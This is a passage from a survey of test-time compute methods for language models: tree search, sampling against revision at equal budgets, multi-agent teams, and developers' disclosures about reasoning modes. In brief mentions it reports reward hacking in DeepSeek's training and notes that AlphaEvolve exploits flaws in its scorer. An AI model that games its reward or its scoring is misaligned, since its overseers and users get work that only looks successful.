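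Monte Carlo tree search uses the results of earlier paths to choose the next one, which makes it harder to run several paths at once and cover more of the tree in the same time. In *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted an unfinished attempt as a visit, so that a new path could start before earlier ones finished. A node's bonus shrinks as soon as one worker starts on it, which steers the next worker elsewhere.

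Their system also stops searching once every open path scores below the acceptance threshold. It scores a path by the product of its step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, so the score can't rise as the path grows, and no path below the threshold can later be accepted. This rule applied to only about 5% of MATH problems, so the researchers also let the system ignore paths with a poor first step, though it may then discard a path that would have been accepted.

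Together, the changes cut the waiting time of the slowest 1% of requests by a factor of up to 2.83. The tests used two older models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell by less than one percentage point. On the AMC23 competition, one model's accuracy dropped from 72.5% to 65.0%, a difference of only three problems out of 40.

### Actions that cannot be undone

To try a second continuation from a node, a search has to return to that node. When the model is only reasoning, this is easy, because the software can feed the earlier text back to it. Zhou and colleagues treat this as the reason tree search suits language models. When the model also acts, however, restoring the text does not undo changes to the environment. If the first branch deleted a file, the second branch starts with a prompt that mentions the file and a disk that no longer contains it. LATS, the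 method Zhou and colleagues propose, therefore assumes that the environment can also be restored to an earlier state. This holds for programming exercises and simulated shops but, as they acknowledge, not everywhere.

SWE-Search uses git snapshots to return to earlier states of the code. It commits every change, and each node in the search tree stores a reference to its commit. To resume from a node, the system checks out that commit. Some web agents instead reset the site and replay their earlier clicks, which works only if the site responds the same way each time. Neither method can undo actions such as sending an email or making a payment.

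A world model avoids the problem because the search can predict the results of actions without taking them, as RAP does with its blocks. The quality of the plan then depends on the predictions. In *GATS*, Williams and Nowicki (2026) tried to make these more reliable with a three-layer world model. The planner first looks for an exact rule stating what an action requires and changes. If there is none, it uses statistics from logs of past actions, and it calls a language model only as a last resort. On 100 artificial planning tasks with dead ends, GATS always reached the goal without calling a language model during planning. Their version of LATS succeeded on 92% of the tasks with 37 calls per task, and ReAct succeeded on 64%.

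These results provide little evidence about learned world models, because the experimenters supplied the exact rules for every action and the planner used only those rules in the main test. Its scoring function also used them to calculate the shortest route to the goal, so most of the problem was ordinary route-finding. When Williams and Nowicki removed the rules, the planner still scored 100% using only the logs, but those logs covered the benchmark's own actions, so it is unknown how well the method would plan with unfamiliar tools.

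### A model that chooses its own node

In all the tree searches above, the model proposes steps and may score them, but a fixed procedure chooses where to continue. TreeFlex, a system from Meta, gives that choice to the model. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFlex*, use one network in two alternating roles:

1. In the Reflection role, the model sees the task and a short summary of every saved node. It picks a node and writes an instruction for what to do there.
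2. The software restores that node's context and, in programming tasks, its snapshot of the code.
3. In the Execution role, the model sees only the path to that node. It works with ordinary tools until it saves a new node or proposes a solution.
4. Back in the Reflection role, the model accepts the proposal or picks another node.

The search uses no UCB rule and doesn't score nodes. A score would rate each node separately, but a discovery in another branch can make an older node valuable. A score also doesn't indicate what to do after returning to a node.

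The researchers used reinforcement learning to train both roles together. For each task, the model ran eight complete searches, each rewarded 1 for success or 0 for failure. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successful searches get a training signal of +0.75 and the failed ones −0.25, before scaling. The signal applied to everything the model wrote during a search, including its choices of node. In a successful search, a turn with a faulty tool call lost the whole reward, and in web research a turn that strayed outside the instruction lost a fifth of it. The rewards did not favour any particular tree shape.

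The main baseline was FoldAgent, which sends subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only a short report of each, so it cannot resume the discarded work. The experiments tested research with BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require evidence from several documents in a fixed collection, and software engineering with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues. All systems had the same limit on the length of the model's context.

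| System | Research questions, before and after training | Software issues, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct loop | 36.2% → 41.5% | not tested |
| FoldAgent | 33.1% → 42.8% | 31.7% → 43.3% |
| FoldAgent with a more detailed prompt | not tested | 49.5% → 45.2% |
| TreeFlex | 43.6% → 48.8% | 51.1% → 54.9% |

TreeFlex scored highest in every column, but its lead over the plain loop on research questions was about seven points both before and after training. This lead therefore came from the saved nodes and the two roles, and learning to navigate did not widen it. On software issues, TreeFlex's 11.6-point lead over the trained FoldAgent overstates its advantage, because the untrained FoldAgent with a better prompt came within 5.4 points of the trained TreeFlex.

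TreeFlex also used far more computation. A research question took an average of 30.4 searches and page reads, compared with 5.4 for the plain loop, and a software issue took 29 minutes, compared with 6 for FoldAgent. Neither extra attempts nor a larger memory alone explains the research result. A vote among five plain loops used 27 searches and page reads but scored only 44.0%, and a plain loop with almost eight times as much room for text scored 42.7%. The models had only 4 and 9 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues ran each training set-up only once.

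In TreeFlex, selection and control depend on each other. Selection consists of saving nodes as candidates and accepting one as the answer. Control consists of choosing each node based on earlier results, then using the new result to inform the next choice. Monte Carlo tree search also uses feedback to guide its search, but through a formula that its designers wrote. TreeFlex learned to guide its search from success and failure, so there is no written formula for predicting when it will return to an abandoned branch.

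Training could also change how much the system searched. On software issues, the share of runs that ever returned to an earlier node fell from 43.0% to 12.2%, while the success rate rose. Most of the trained agent's runs therefore followed a single path and counted as control, even though the software allowed search. On research questions, the share of searches with at least one branching point rose slightly during training, from 53% to 59%. Because the same design can mostly search or mostly follow one path, the only way to tell which it did is to check the record of the run.

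## Comparisons of sampling and revision at equal budgets

TreeFlex answered more research questions than a plain agent loop, but it also made more than five times as many searches and page reads. To find out whether selection or control makes better use of extra computation, an experiment has to give both the same amount. Only a few experiments do this, and their results depend on what they count as computation.

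### What an equal budget can hide

The simplest way to equalize budgets is to count answers, for example by comparing eight independent samples with a chain of eight revisions. But some answers take far more tokens than others, and choosing among the samples can use tokens too. A vote or unit tests use none, while a model that judges the candidates can use as many as another attempt. The token use of critiques is also easy to underestimate. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded a critique that used 58,173 tokens to produce 255 characters of feedback.

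A revision loop may also stop early because the model approves its own first answer. In the same experiments, both methods could use up to four times the tokens allowed for a single answer. On mathematics problems with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, revision cost an average of $0.096, while sampling and judging cost $0.176. Because a method can use less than its limit, a fair report also needs the actual cost.

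### Easy and hard questions before reasoning models

The best-known early comparison is *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which used a PaLM 2 model and 500 MATH problems. Prompting alone rarely made models of that time revise well, so the researchers trained theirs on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. In training, the model had never seen a right answer that it should leave unchanged, and it turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones. The researchers therefore used a verifier or a vote to choose among all the answers in a chain of revisions, so the revision side of the comparison also included selection.

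They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them. With 128 answers per problem, a single long chain of revisions worked best on the easier problems, while splitting the answers among several shorter chains worked best on the harder ones. They reason that a first answer to an easy problem is usually on the right track and needs only local repairs, whereas a hard problem may need a different approach.

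Choosing the mix of sampling and revision by problem difficulty beat best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256. This budget included the verifier's computation, but not the 2,048 samples per problem that the researchers used to estimate difficulty. The saving is therefore what a good allocation could achieve if estimating difficulty took almost no computation.

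### Reasoning models that repeat themselves

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with reasoning models that had no special training in revision. This time, independent samples did better than revision in both mathematics and programming.

The researchers tested three explanations for the gap. One was that independent samples benefited from having a vote or tests choose among them, but applying the same rule to the answers in a revision chain did not close the gap. Another was that longer inputs made revision less accurate, but adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the input left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy almost unchanged, at 63.2% compared with 62.2%.

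The third explanation, that models explore less when they can see their earlier answers, fit the evidence best. With those answers in view, models reasoned more briefly and produced more similar solutions. In one chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth answers. Because revision used less reasoning per answer, comparing equal numbers of answers somewhat favoured independent samples.

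When the models were shown their programs' errors on the benchmark's hidden tests, revision caught up with sampling for two of the three models. A real user would not have those tests, but the result suggests that much of the weakness of revision comes from asking a model to reconsider without giving it new information.

### One long run or ten short ones

Agents that use tools receive new information during a run. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared one long run with up to ten independent runs that split the same total number of tokens (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They averaged the results over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

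| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens needed before ten runs did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

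The first two benchmarks gave the models no tools, so the models lost little by starting over. On the other three, the models used tools, and each of the ten short runs needed enough tokens to make progress. The figures for ten runs measure coverage, so they assume perfect selection. That assumption is least realistic for the medical questions because they have no test suite.

Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. There were only 12 FrontierMath tasks, but the gain from splitting also tended to shrink with newer models on the other four benchmarks.

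### Charging for every call

Yang and colleagues dropped the assumption of perfect selection and measured the cost of every model call in dollars. Their benchmark, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks: 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 command-line tasks. They fixed the tasks before testing any of the methods. They tested five low-cost models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5. They used Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, as a stronger reference.

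Each low-cost model answered once as a baseline. On the mathematics and programming problems, the researchers compared this with three methods:

- With two samples, a vote chose the answer in mathematics, and the examples published with the problem served as tests in programming.
- With three samples, the same model read all three and chose one.
- In revision, the model criticized its answer and rewrote it if it found a fault.

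Agent tasks required different versions, in which the model compared plans or reviewed its work as it went. The table gives the average change from answering once, in percentage points.

| Domain | Two candidates | Three candidates and a judge | Revision or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| App workflows | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command-line tasks | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

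The revision tests used only DeepSeek Flash and Qwen3-Next because the other models' context windows were too small. The first figure for mathematics is weak evidence about voting, because a second answer can never outvote the first.

The large loss in programming came mostly from the judging stage. Across the five models, answering once solved 419 of 500 cases, while the judge's choices solved only 376, even though the stored candidates included a correct program in at least 457. When Yang and colleagues instead selected from the same candidates the program that passed the most public examples, they solved 453 cases and reduced costs by 12–49%.

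Most of that difference came from cases where the process ended without a usable choice and the system submitted nothing, rather than from bad judgement. Submitting the first non-empty program in those cases raised the total from 376 to 437 without adding to the budget. Selection using the public examples was also more accurate. In the 98 cases with both right and wrong candidates, it picked a right one 94 times, compared with 78 for the judge with this fallback.

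Mathematics problems came with no such examples. On 292 stored sets of three answers, the judge with the fallback got 186 right and a majority vote got 182. The difference is too small to show that judging is better, and voting cost 12–21% less.

Money was often better spent on a better model than on more computation. DeepSeek Flash solved 99 of the 100 programming problems by answering once, at $0.013 per problem, and no other method tested beat that. In mathematics, it solved 52 of 60 problems with three samples and a judge, at $0.176 per problem, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 at $0.103. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, which is about half as much, DeepSeek Flash cost less than Opus but was still less accurate.

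### When revision pays

Revision can be judged by two rates. Let p be the share of answers that are right before revision, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it damages. Revision then turns (1 − p)r of all answers from wrong to right and pd from right to wrong, so accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − p)r − pd.

This is positive when r is greater than p(r + d), or

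p < r/(r + d).

Suppose revision corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong. Revision then raises accuracy only if the model starts below a threshold of 0.3/0.4, or 75%. A model that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 gains 12 and loses 6, so it ends with 66. A model that starts with 90 gains 3 and loses 9, so it ends with 84.

The rule also explains why GPT-4 lost accuracy when it reviewed its answers to GSM8K problems. At its initial accuracy of 95.5%, revision helps only if the repair rate is more than 21 times the damage rate.

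*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) split accuracy after revision into the ability to keep right answers and the ability to fix wrong ones. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models accuracy over many rounds of revision. If the repair rate r and the rate d at which right answers become wrong stay constant, each round changes the accuracy a to (1 − r − d)a + r. In the example, a model that starts at 60% reaches 66%, 69.6% and 71.8%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 84%, 80.4% and 78.2%. Both approach 75%, which is also the threshold. The theory describes repeated attempts at one question. On a whole benchmark, the repair rate would probably fall from round to round, because the model repairs the easiest errors first.

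In SELF-POT, revision changed two of 320 mathematics and programming answers from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, leaving the total number of correct answers unchanged. In one of the two improvements, the model filled in an answer it had first left empty. One of the two losses occurred because a critique ran out of tokens and the system then discarded a correct program.

### Workflows where actions persist

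In the app workflows, an agent's actions changed the simulated apps, and the rules forbade resetting them or working in separate copies, so the agent could not make several attempts and keep the best outcome. Instead, the model drafted two or four plans, chose one, and carried it out. DeepSeek Flash completed 78 of 160 workflows without this method, 82 with two plans, and 81 with four.

The test provides almost no evidence about the value of comparing plans for two other models. GPT-OSS failed at one of the required stages in 117 of 160 workflows with two plans, and MiniMax in 159. They often wrote tool commands where the software required a plan or a choice, or gave no final plan. The average losses in the table therefore reflect a poor fit between these models and the software as well as any weakness in the method.

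The review method had DeepSeek Flash stop after every two steps to check its progress and advise itself on what to do next. Its success rate fell from 48.7% to 34.4%. It completed 11 workflows that it had failed without the reviews, but failed 34 that it had previously completed.

This is not evidence against feedback from the environment, because the agent read the apps' responses with or without the reviews. The reviews added only the agent's opinion of its own work. It is also unclear how the reviews caused the failures. The two versions ran separately, so the 34 lost workflows are not observed cases of a good run going wrong after a review.

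### Agents that share discoveries

Independent samples waste information, since one attempt may rediscover what another has already found. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) ran several copies of a model at the same time and let them exchange results through shared files. Each copy had to choose a different approach and could adopt another's only after seeing a clearly better result.

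Their main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player must work out the rules. They summarize the result as k communicating agents matching about 4k independent ones. In the detailed results, three Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents working together matched 13 independent agents, and five matched 33. The independent agents needed 3.8 times as many output tokens to match the team of three and 4.9 times as many to match the team of five.

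However, the team of five completed only 8.0% of its attempts at the games, and all its successes came from four of the 25 games. The benefit was clearest in one of the four, LP85. The team completed it in 65% of its attempts, while no agent working alone completed it in 64 attempts.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task has two stages. Agent A would need two hours for the first stage and six for the second, while agent B would need five hours and then one. If they work separately, B finishes first, after six hours. If A shares its solution to the first stage, B can complete the second in one more hour, so the team finishes in three. In general, independent agents take the shortest total time of any one agent, while a team takes the sum of the shortest times for each stage.

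The model assumes that agents can recognize progress and share it without using any of their budget. The task of writing a program to pack irregular pieces into a rectangle came close to meeting these conditions, because agents could request a score as often as they liked. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most others, but its version was slow. A second agent reimplemented the idea from a message and made it fast enough to use, and a third extended it to count contact with the rectangle's walls. The best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945, while the best of 60 agents working alone for the same time scored 0.883.

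In the games, independent agents did better than coordinating agents when each had less than about 400,000 output tokens, because the overhead of coordinating outweighed the benefit. In a test on two games, five agents sharing one agent's normal allowance of moves did worse than a single agent with the full allowance.

Independent agents also did slightly better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose final tests run only after the agents have finished. At least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4% of tasks, compared with 60.7% for a team of two. The independent pair did better partly because those tests were used to pick out the successful run, while the team had to submit a single shared result.

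Stronger models have since saturated ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that model scored 99.9% when the software running it preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7% with the standard harness. The results from Park and colleagues therefore show how much communication helped a model that could barely play the games, but not how much it would help a model that can already solve them alone.

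### What decides between the designs

A loop uses a second attempt better than independent sampling does if the first attempt makes the second more likely to succeed. Suppose a model repairs the median function 30% of the time, and the tests reliably recognize a correct repair. Two independent attempts succeed 51% of the time. If the error message raises the second attempt's chance to 60%, a loop succeeds 72% of the time. If the model mostly copies its failed repair and that chance drops to 10%, the loop succeeds only 37% of the time.

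Even very simple feedback can help. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to HLE questions and told them only whether each answer was right. Repeated submission raised their success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it.

The quality and timing of the check matter too. Best-of-n can use a test that runs only after the work is finished, but a loop or a communicating team needs a check that measures progress during the work.

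If actions are irreversible, the system has to choose among candidates before the agent acts, as with the plans in the app workflows, and the agent still needs feedback once it begins. When attempts are reversible and the check is good, a system can combine sampling and revision by choosing at each stage whether to start over or build on earlier work.

In *ODSA*, Meng and Zhang (2026) let a language model choose whether to request a new solution, have existing ones compared and combined, or send an answer for verification. Across three models, the system raised accuracy on HLE by 4.7 to 18.0 percentage points over a single call. The single call used less computation, so these gains do not show whether the model's choices were better than drawing a fixed number of samples with the same amount of computation.

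## What developers have disclosed about their systems since 2024

The researchers who ran these comparisons controlled the software around the models, so they knew how many answers it sampled and how it chose among them. For commercial systems, outsiders depend on announcements, technical reports, documentation and prices. Developers have described some designs step by step and others in a single phrase, and observers have often guessed at the missing details.

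### What OpenAI said about o1

OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. The company stated in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that reinforcement learning had taught the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one failed. Accuracy rose smoothly with more training and with more computation per answer. OpenAI did not describe the training algorithm, and it showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought.

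Some of o1's reported scores came from generating many answers to each problem and selecting one. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one sample, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. On GPQA Diamond, voting raised the score by less than one percentage point. The dispute was about whether o1 also compared hidden alternatives in ordinary use, when a user asked it a single question.

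### Guesses about a hidden search

Soon after OpenAI released o1, the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert at first guessed, in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, that the model wrote several candidates for each reasoning step, rated them itself, and continued from the best. Lambert also guessed that users would get a fixed number of candidates and that OpenAI could raise the number for evaluations.

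Lambert gave three reasons for thinking that OpenAI's o1 used search. OpenAI's plot of accuracy against computation seemed to require a setting that controlled how much the model searched. The published chains of thought returned to earlier steps and checked them. The early version also cost $60 per million output tokens, a high price for a model that Lambert doubted was larger than GPT-4o. An OpenAI representative had called o1 a "model" and "not a system", but Lambert pointed out that this didn't rule out search, because one network could both write and rate the steps.

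This evidence was weak because a company can set any price, and a model may abandon an idea in its written output without there having been a hidden alternative.

Later that autumn, Rush and Ritter set out four hypotheses, which they called suspects, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*. They drew on published research, conversations with experts, and rumours. They assumed that the finished product was a single model writing one coherent chain of thought, so the hypotheses differ mainly in how the model learned to write it.

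| Hypothesis | How training would work | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample many chains, keep the successful ones, train on them | Simple, and it had worked before | No evidence that it teaches correction or planning |
| Process rewards | Use scores for single steps to guide sampling, then train on the successes | Guidance on steps is effective | May not be enough for planning |
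| Search, as in the game program AlphaZero | Run a guided search, train the model and the guide on the results, repeat | A major success in games | Complex, costly, and at odds with OpenAI's comments |
| Learning to correct | Start from failed chains, find corrections that succeed, train on the whole text | Teaches correction and planning | Complex training and little evidence |

Every row involves selection during training, but none requires selection when the model answers a user. Rush and Ritter describe, as an example, a method that runs a tree search, writes out the whole search as one text, including dead ends and backtracking, and trains a model on that text. The trained model then writes a single chain that looks like a search, without software to track alternative branches.

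By December 2024, Lambert had changed position. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argues that o1 produces one long chain of thought shaped by reinforcement learning, with no tree search and no rewards for single steps. Lambert showed that OpenAI could have made its plot without a setting for answer length, by asking each question many times, grouping the answers by length, and scoring each group. When Lambert's own team trained a model on checkable answers for longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases such as "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain. On this account, the search took place during training, when the algorithm tried many outputs and reinforced the ones that worked.

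### OpenAI's account of its contest systems

In February 2025, OpenAI reported in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* that o1 runs and refines its programs within a single sample, and that the strategies of its successor, o3, emerged from reinforcement learning without human-designed methods for coding. This supports Lambert's second account of how the models work in ordinary use. It does not settle how OpenAI trained them, because the paper gives no details of the training algorithm.

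The paper also describes a large selection system, o1-ioi, which OpenAI entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It worked in five steps:

1. A version of o1 with extra training in programming wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem.
2. The model wrote code to generate 256 test inputs and more code to check that the inputs were valid.
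3. The system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on every input.
4. It ranked the groups by a learned score and by test results, with a penalty for each program it had already submitted from a group.
5. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest part.

The last step also used feedback from the contest's judge. When the judge accepted a program for one part, the system stopped working on that part. For harder parts that included the solved one, it then rejected any candidate whose outputs disagreed with those of the accepted program.

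This system scored 213 of 600 points, while 50 random submissions per problem would have averaged 156. The same model scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold, when it was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. As in the experiments of Brown and colleagues, the samples contained far more correct answers than the selector could identify.

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 396 with only 50 submissions per problem and no clustering. OpenAI still drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, although the result is often taken to mean that reasoning models made selection unnecessary. It didn't try o3 with the o1-ioi pipeline, so the scores don't show how much a better selection method would have raised o3's score.

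When a fast program was hard to verify, OpenAI's o3 often wrote a slow but simple one, ran both on small random inputs, and compared the results. The model did this itself, whereas OpenAI's engineers had built a similar comparison into o1-ioi by hand. In o3, the comparison is part of an agent loop because the model reads the result and can revise its program.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025 with its weights and a much fuller account of its training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with a version called R1-Zero, which they trained by reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs. A program rewarded each output for a correct final answer and for the required format, and ignored the quality of the reasoning. As in the later TreeFlex, the training signal for output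 i compared its reward r_i with the group's average, here with the scaling written out:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If all 16 outputs have the right format but only four have the right answer, each of those four gets +1.73 and each of the other 12 gets −0.58. If all 16 receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its outputs grew longer and contained more checking and more alternative approaches, although nobody had written examples of these for it. The underlying model might already have picked up such habits from AI-generated text on the web, so Guo and colleagues repeated the training on a small Qwen model that predates o1. That model reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

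R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1 itself, DeepSeek used four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It sampled new outputs, discarded the poor ones, and fine-tuned the model on the rest along with other kinds of text.
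4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. For the same reason, it used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

Process reward models failed for related reasons. Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. Labels from models were unreliable, and human labels took too long to collect at scale. The learned reward model was also prone to reward hacking, and retraining it took more computation. Guo and colleagues still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues had used them, but concluded that their benefit in large-scale training did not justify the extra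 computation.

Guo and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo tree search, using a value model to score unfinished answers. They planned to find good answers by search, train both the language model and the value model on them, and repeat, as AlphaZero had done for board games. But text has so many possible continuations that they had to cap the number per node, and the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model guided every step of the search, and they could not train it well enough for the cycle to keep producing improvements. They add that these setbacks do not rule out building a good reasoning model with either approach.

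R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, and o1 scored 79.2%. A developer could therefore match o1 on this test without process rewards or tree search. This made Lambert's second account much more plausible, but it is not direct evidence of what OpenAI did.

Choosing among multiple sampled answers still improved R1's results after training. A majority vote raised its AIME score to 86.7%, and at least one of 64 samples was correct on 90.0% of the problems. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, improved only from 9.3% to 13.4% with a majority vote over 64 samples.

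### Parallel modes as paid products

In 2025, developers began to sell this kind of selection, or something close to it, as a premium mode. They differ widely in how much they have disclosed.

Anthropic gave the clearest description, in the notes to its Claude 4 models' scores in May 2025. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* quotes the company as saying that it obtained a second set of results by sampling several sequences and picking the best with an internal scoring model. This is best-of-n with a learned verifier. According to Interconnects, users had no access to this version. They could use a near-instant mode and an extended mode that alternated between reasoning and tool use, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*.

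OpenAI has disclosed the least. In its documentation for *o1-pro*, *o3-pro* and *GPT-5 pro*, it states only that each model "uses more compute to think harder". The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3-pro may be too smart for small talk* reports that some observers suspect the model makes several passes at each question and uses a kind of consensus. VentureBeat reported that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 at ten times the price per token. Users already pay for a longer chain of thought through the number of tokens, so a higher price per token suggests extra computation that isn't included in the token count, such as discarded attempts, though it could also reflect a larger profit margin.

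xAI launched Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company wrote that parallel computation let the model consider several hypotheses at once. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* quotes a fuller description, in which independent agents work in parallel and then cross-evaluate their outputs. Elon Musk explained, as quoted in Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI*, that often only one agent finds the trick and then shares it with the others. A majority vote would discard that agent's answer, so the comparison must use something other than a count of answers if Musk's account is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, Scientific American gave scores of 38.6% for Grok 4 with tools and 44.4% for Heavy. Access cost $300 a month, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

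Google released Deep Think to subscribers in August 2025. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes a model that generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before it answers. Google also used reinforcement learning to train the model to use these longer reasoning paths. Combining ideas only partly fits the definition of selection, because parts of a rejected candidate can remain in the answer. Google has not said what determines which parts the model keeps.

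The industry assumed that Grok Heavy, o3-pro and the Deep Research products did not all use the same design. In a review of Grok 4 Heavy, Interconnects concluded that outsiders had too little information to tell which of them were similar.

### Search with an automatic judge

Developers have disclosed more about selection where a program can score the results. Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve in a white paper in May 2025. A user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any version of it. Gemini models propose changes, and the system runs and scores each new version, storing promising ones in a database to show the models in later rounds. One result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method.

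AlphaEvolve selects versions by score, and this feedback also guides the search, because the scores determine which versions the models see next. It works only on problems that can be scored automatically, and it will exploit any fault in the scoring.

Hand-built selection was also used again on programming olympiad problems. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, describe NVIDIA's GenCluster, which generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups, and submits from them in turn. With the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B, it reached the gold-medal level at IOI 2025, the first time a model with public weights had done so. Its design closely resembles that of o1-ioi, so reasoning training had not made such pipelines obsolete. Samadi and colleagues note that developers who announced gold-level results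 with private models often kept their methods secret.

### Agent teams and long-running agents

Many later multi-agent systems divide a task among agents instead of having them make rival attempts at it. In Anthropic's Research feature, introduced in 2025, one agent plans the investigation and creates others to search for different information at the same time, according to a description quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*.

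In February 2026, Anthropic described a larger example, in which 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, and produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. This is mostly feedback control, since each agent's changes became part of the shared program and test results, rather than human supervision, guided the next changes.

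In another Anthropic design, one agent writes a web page and a second operates the live page, scores it on several criteria, and writes a critique. The second agent judges output like a verifier in best-of-n, but the first agent then uses the scores and critique as feedback for another round.

Some products use a single model name for a team of agents. Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* lists an xAI model in which several agents collaborate on research tasks. OpenAI's statement that o1 was a model and not a system would be weak evidence about how a product like this one works.

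Single agents also now work longer without their users. OpenAI's 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model works in Codex, the company's programming tool. Earlier models summarized their work whenever the context filled up, and each summary could lose details such as why a repair had failed. Astra can keep notes and search its earlier contexts. It can also ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but it waits for a reply before making consequential decisions. These features improve control along one path. A separate reviewer, Auto-review, can refuse an action that Astra proposes, which adds a small element of selection.

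### Default modes and their prices

As far as the documents show, most users get a single line of reasoning of adjustable length by default. Anthropic lets Claude Code users set an effort level, and higher effort means more thinking, longer waits and faster use of their allowance. After complaints that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes seemed to freeze on high effort, Anthropic found in tests that medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster.

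GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at launch. A fast mode doubled the price for up to twice the speed, with no extra reasoning. Astra Pro was available only on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how it differs from the standard model. Google limited Deep Think to a fixed number of prompts a day on its Ultra plan, which cost $250 a month at the time of Willison's report, *Deep Think in the Gemini app*.

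Published scores may come from settings that use more computation than the default. OpenAI states that its Astra results are the highest scores across all effort levels. Google's best-known Deep Think result, gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, came from a version that reasons for hours. Subscribers got a faster version that reached bronze level.

### How AI produced recent mathematics

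Developers tend to publish their systems' proofs in full but only part of the process that produced them. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced two results on prime numbers. One shows that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. Julia Stadlmann had already lowered the bound to 240 from 246, where it had stood for more than a decade. OpenAI released the proofs, verification materials and an abridged chain of thought. Other mathematicians can check the proofs, but they can't tell from the abridged record how many attempts failed.

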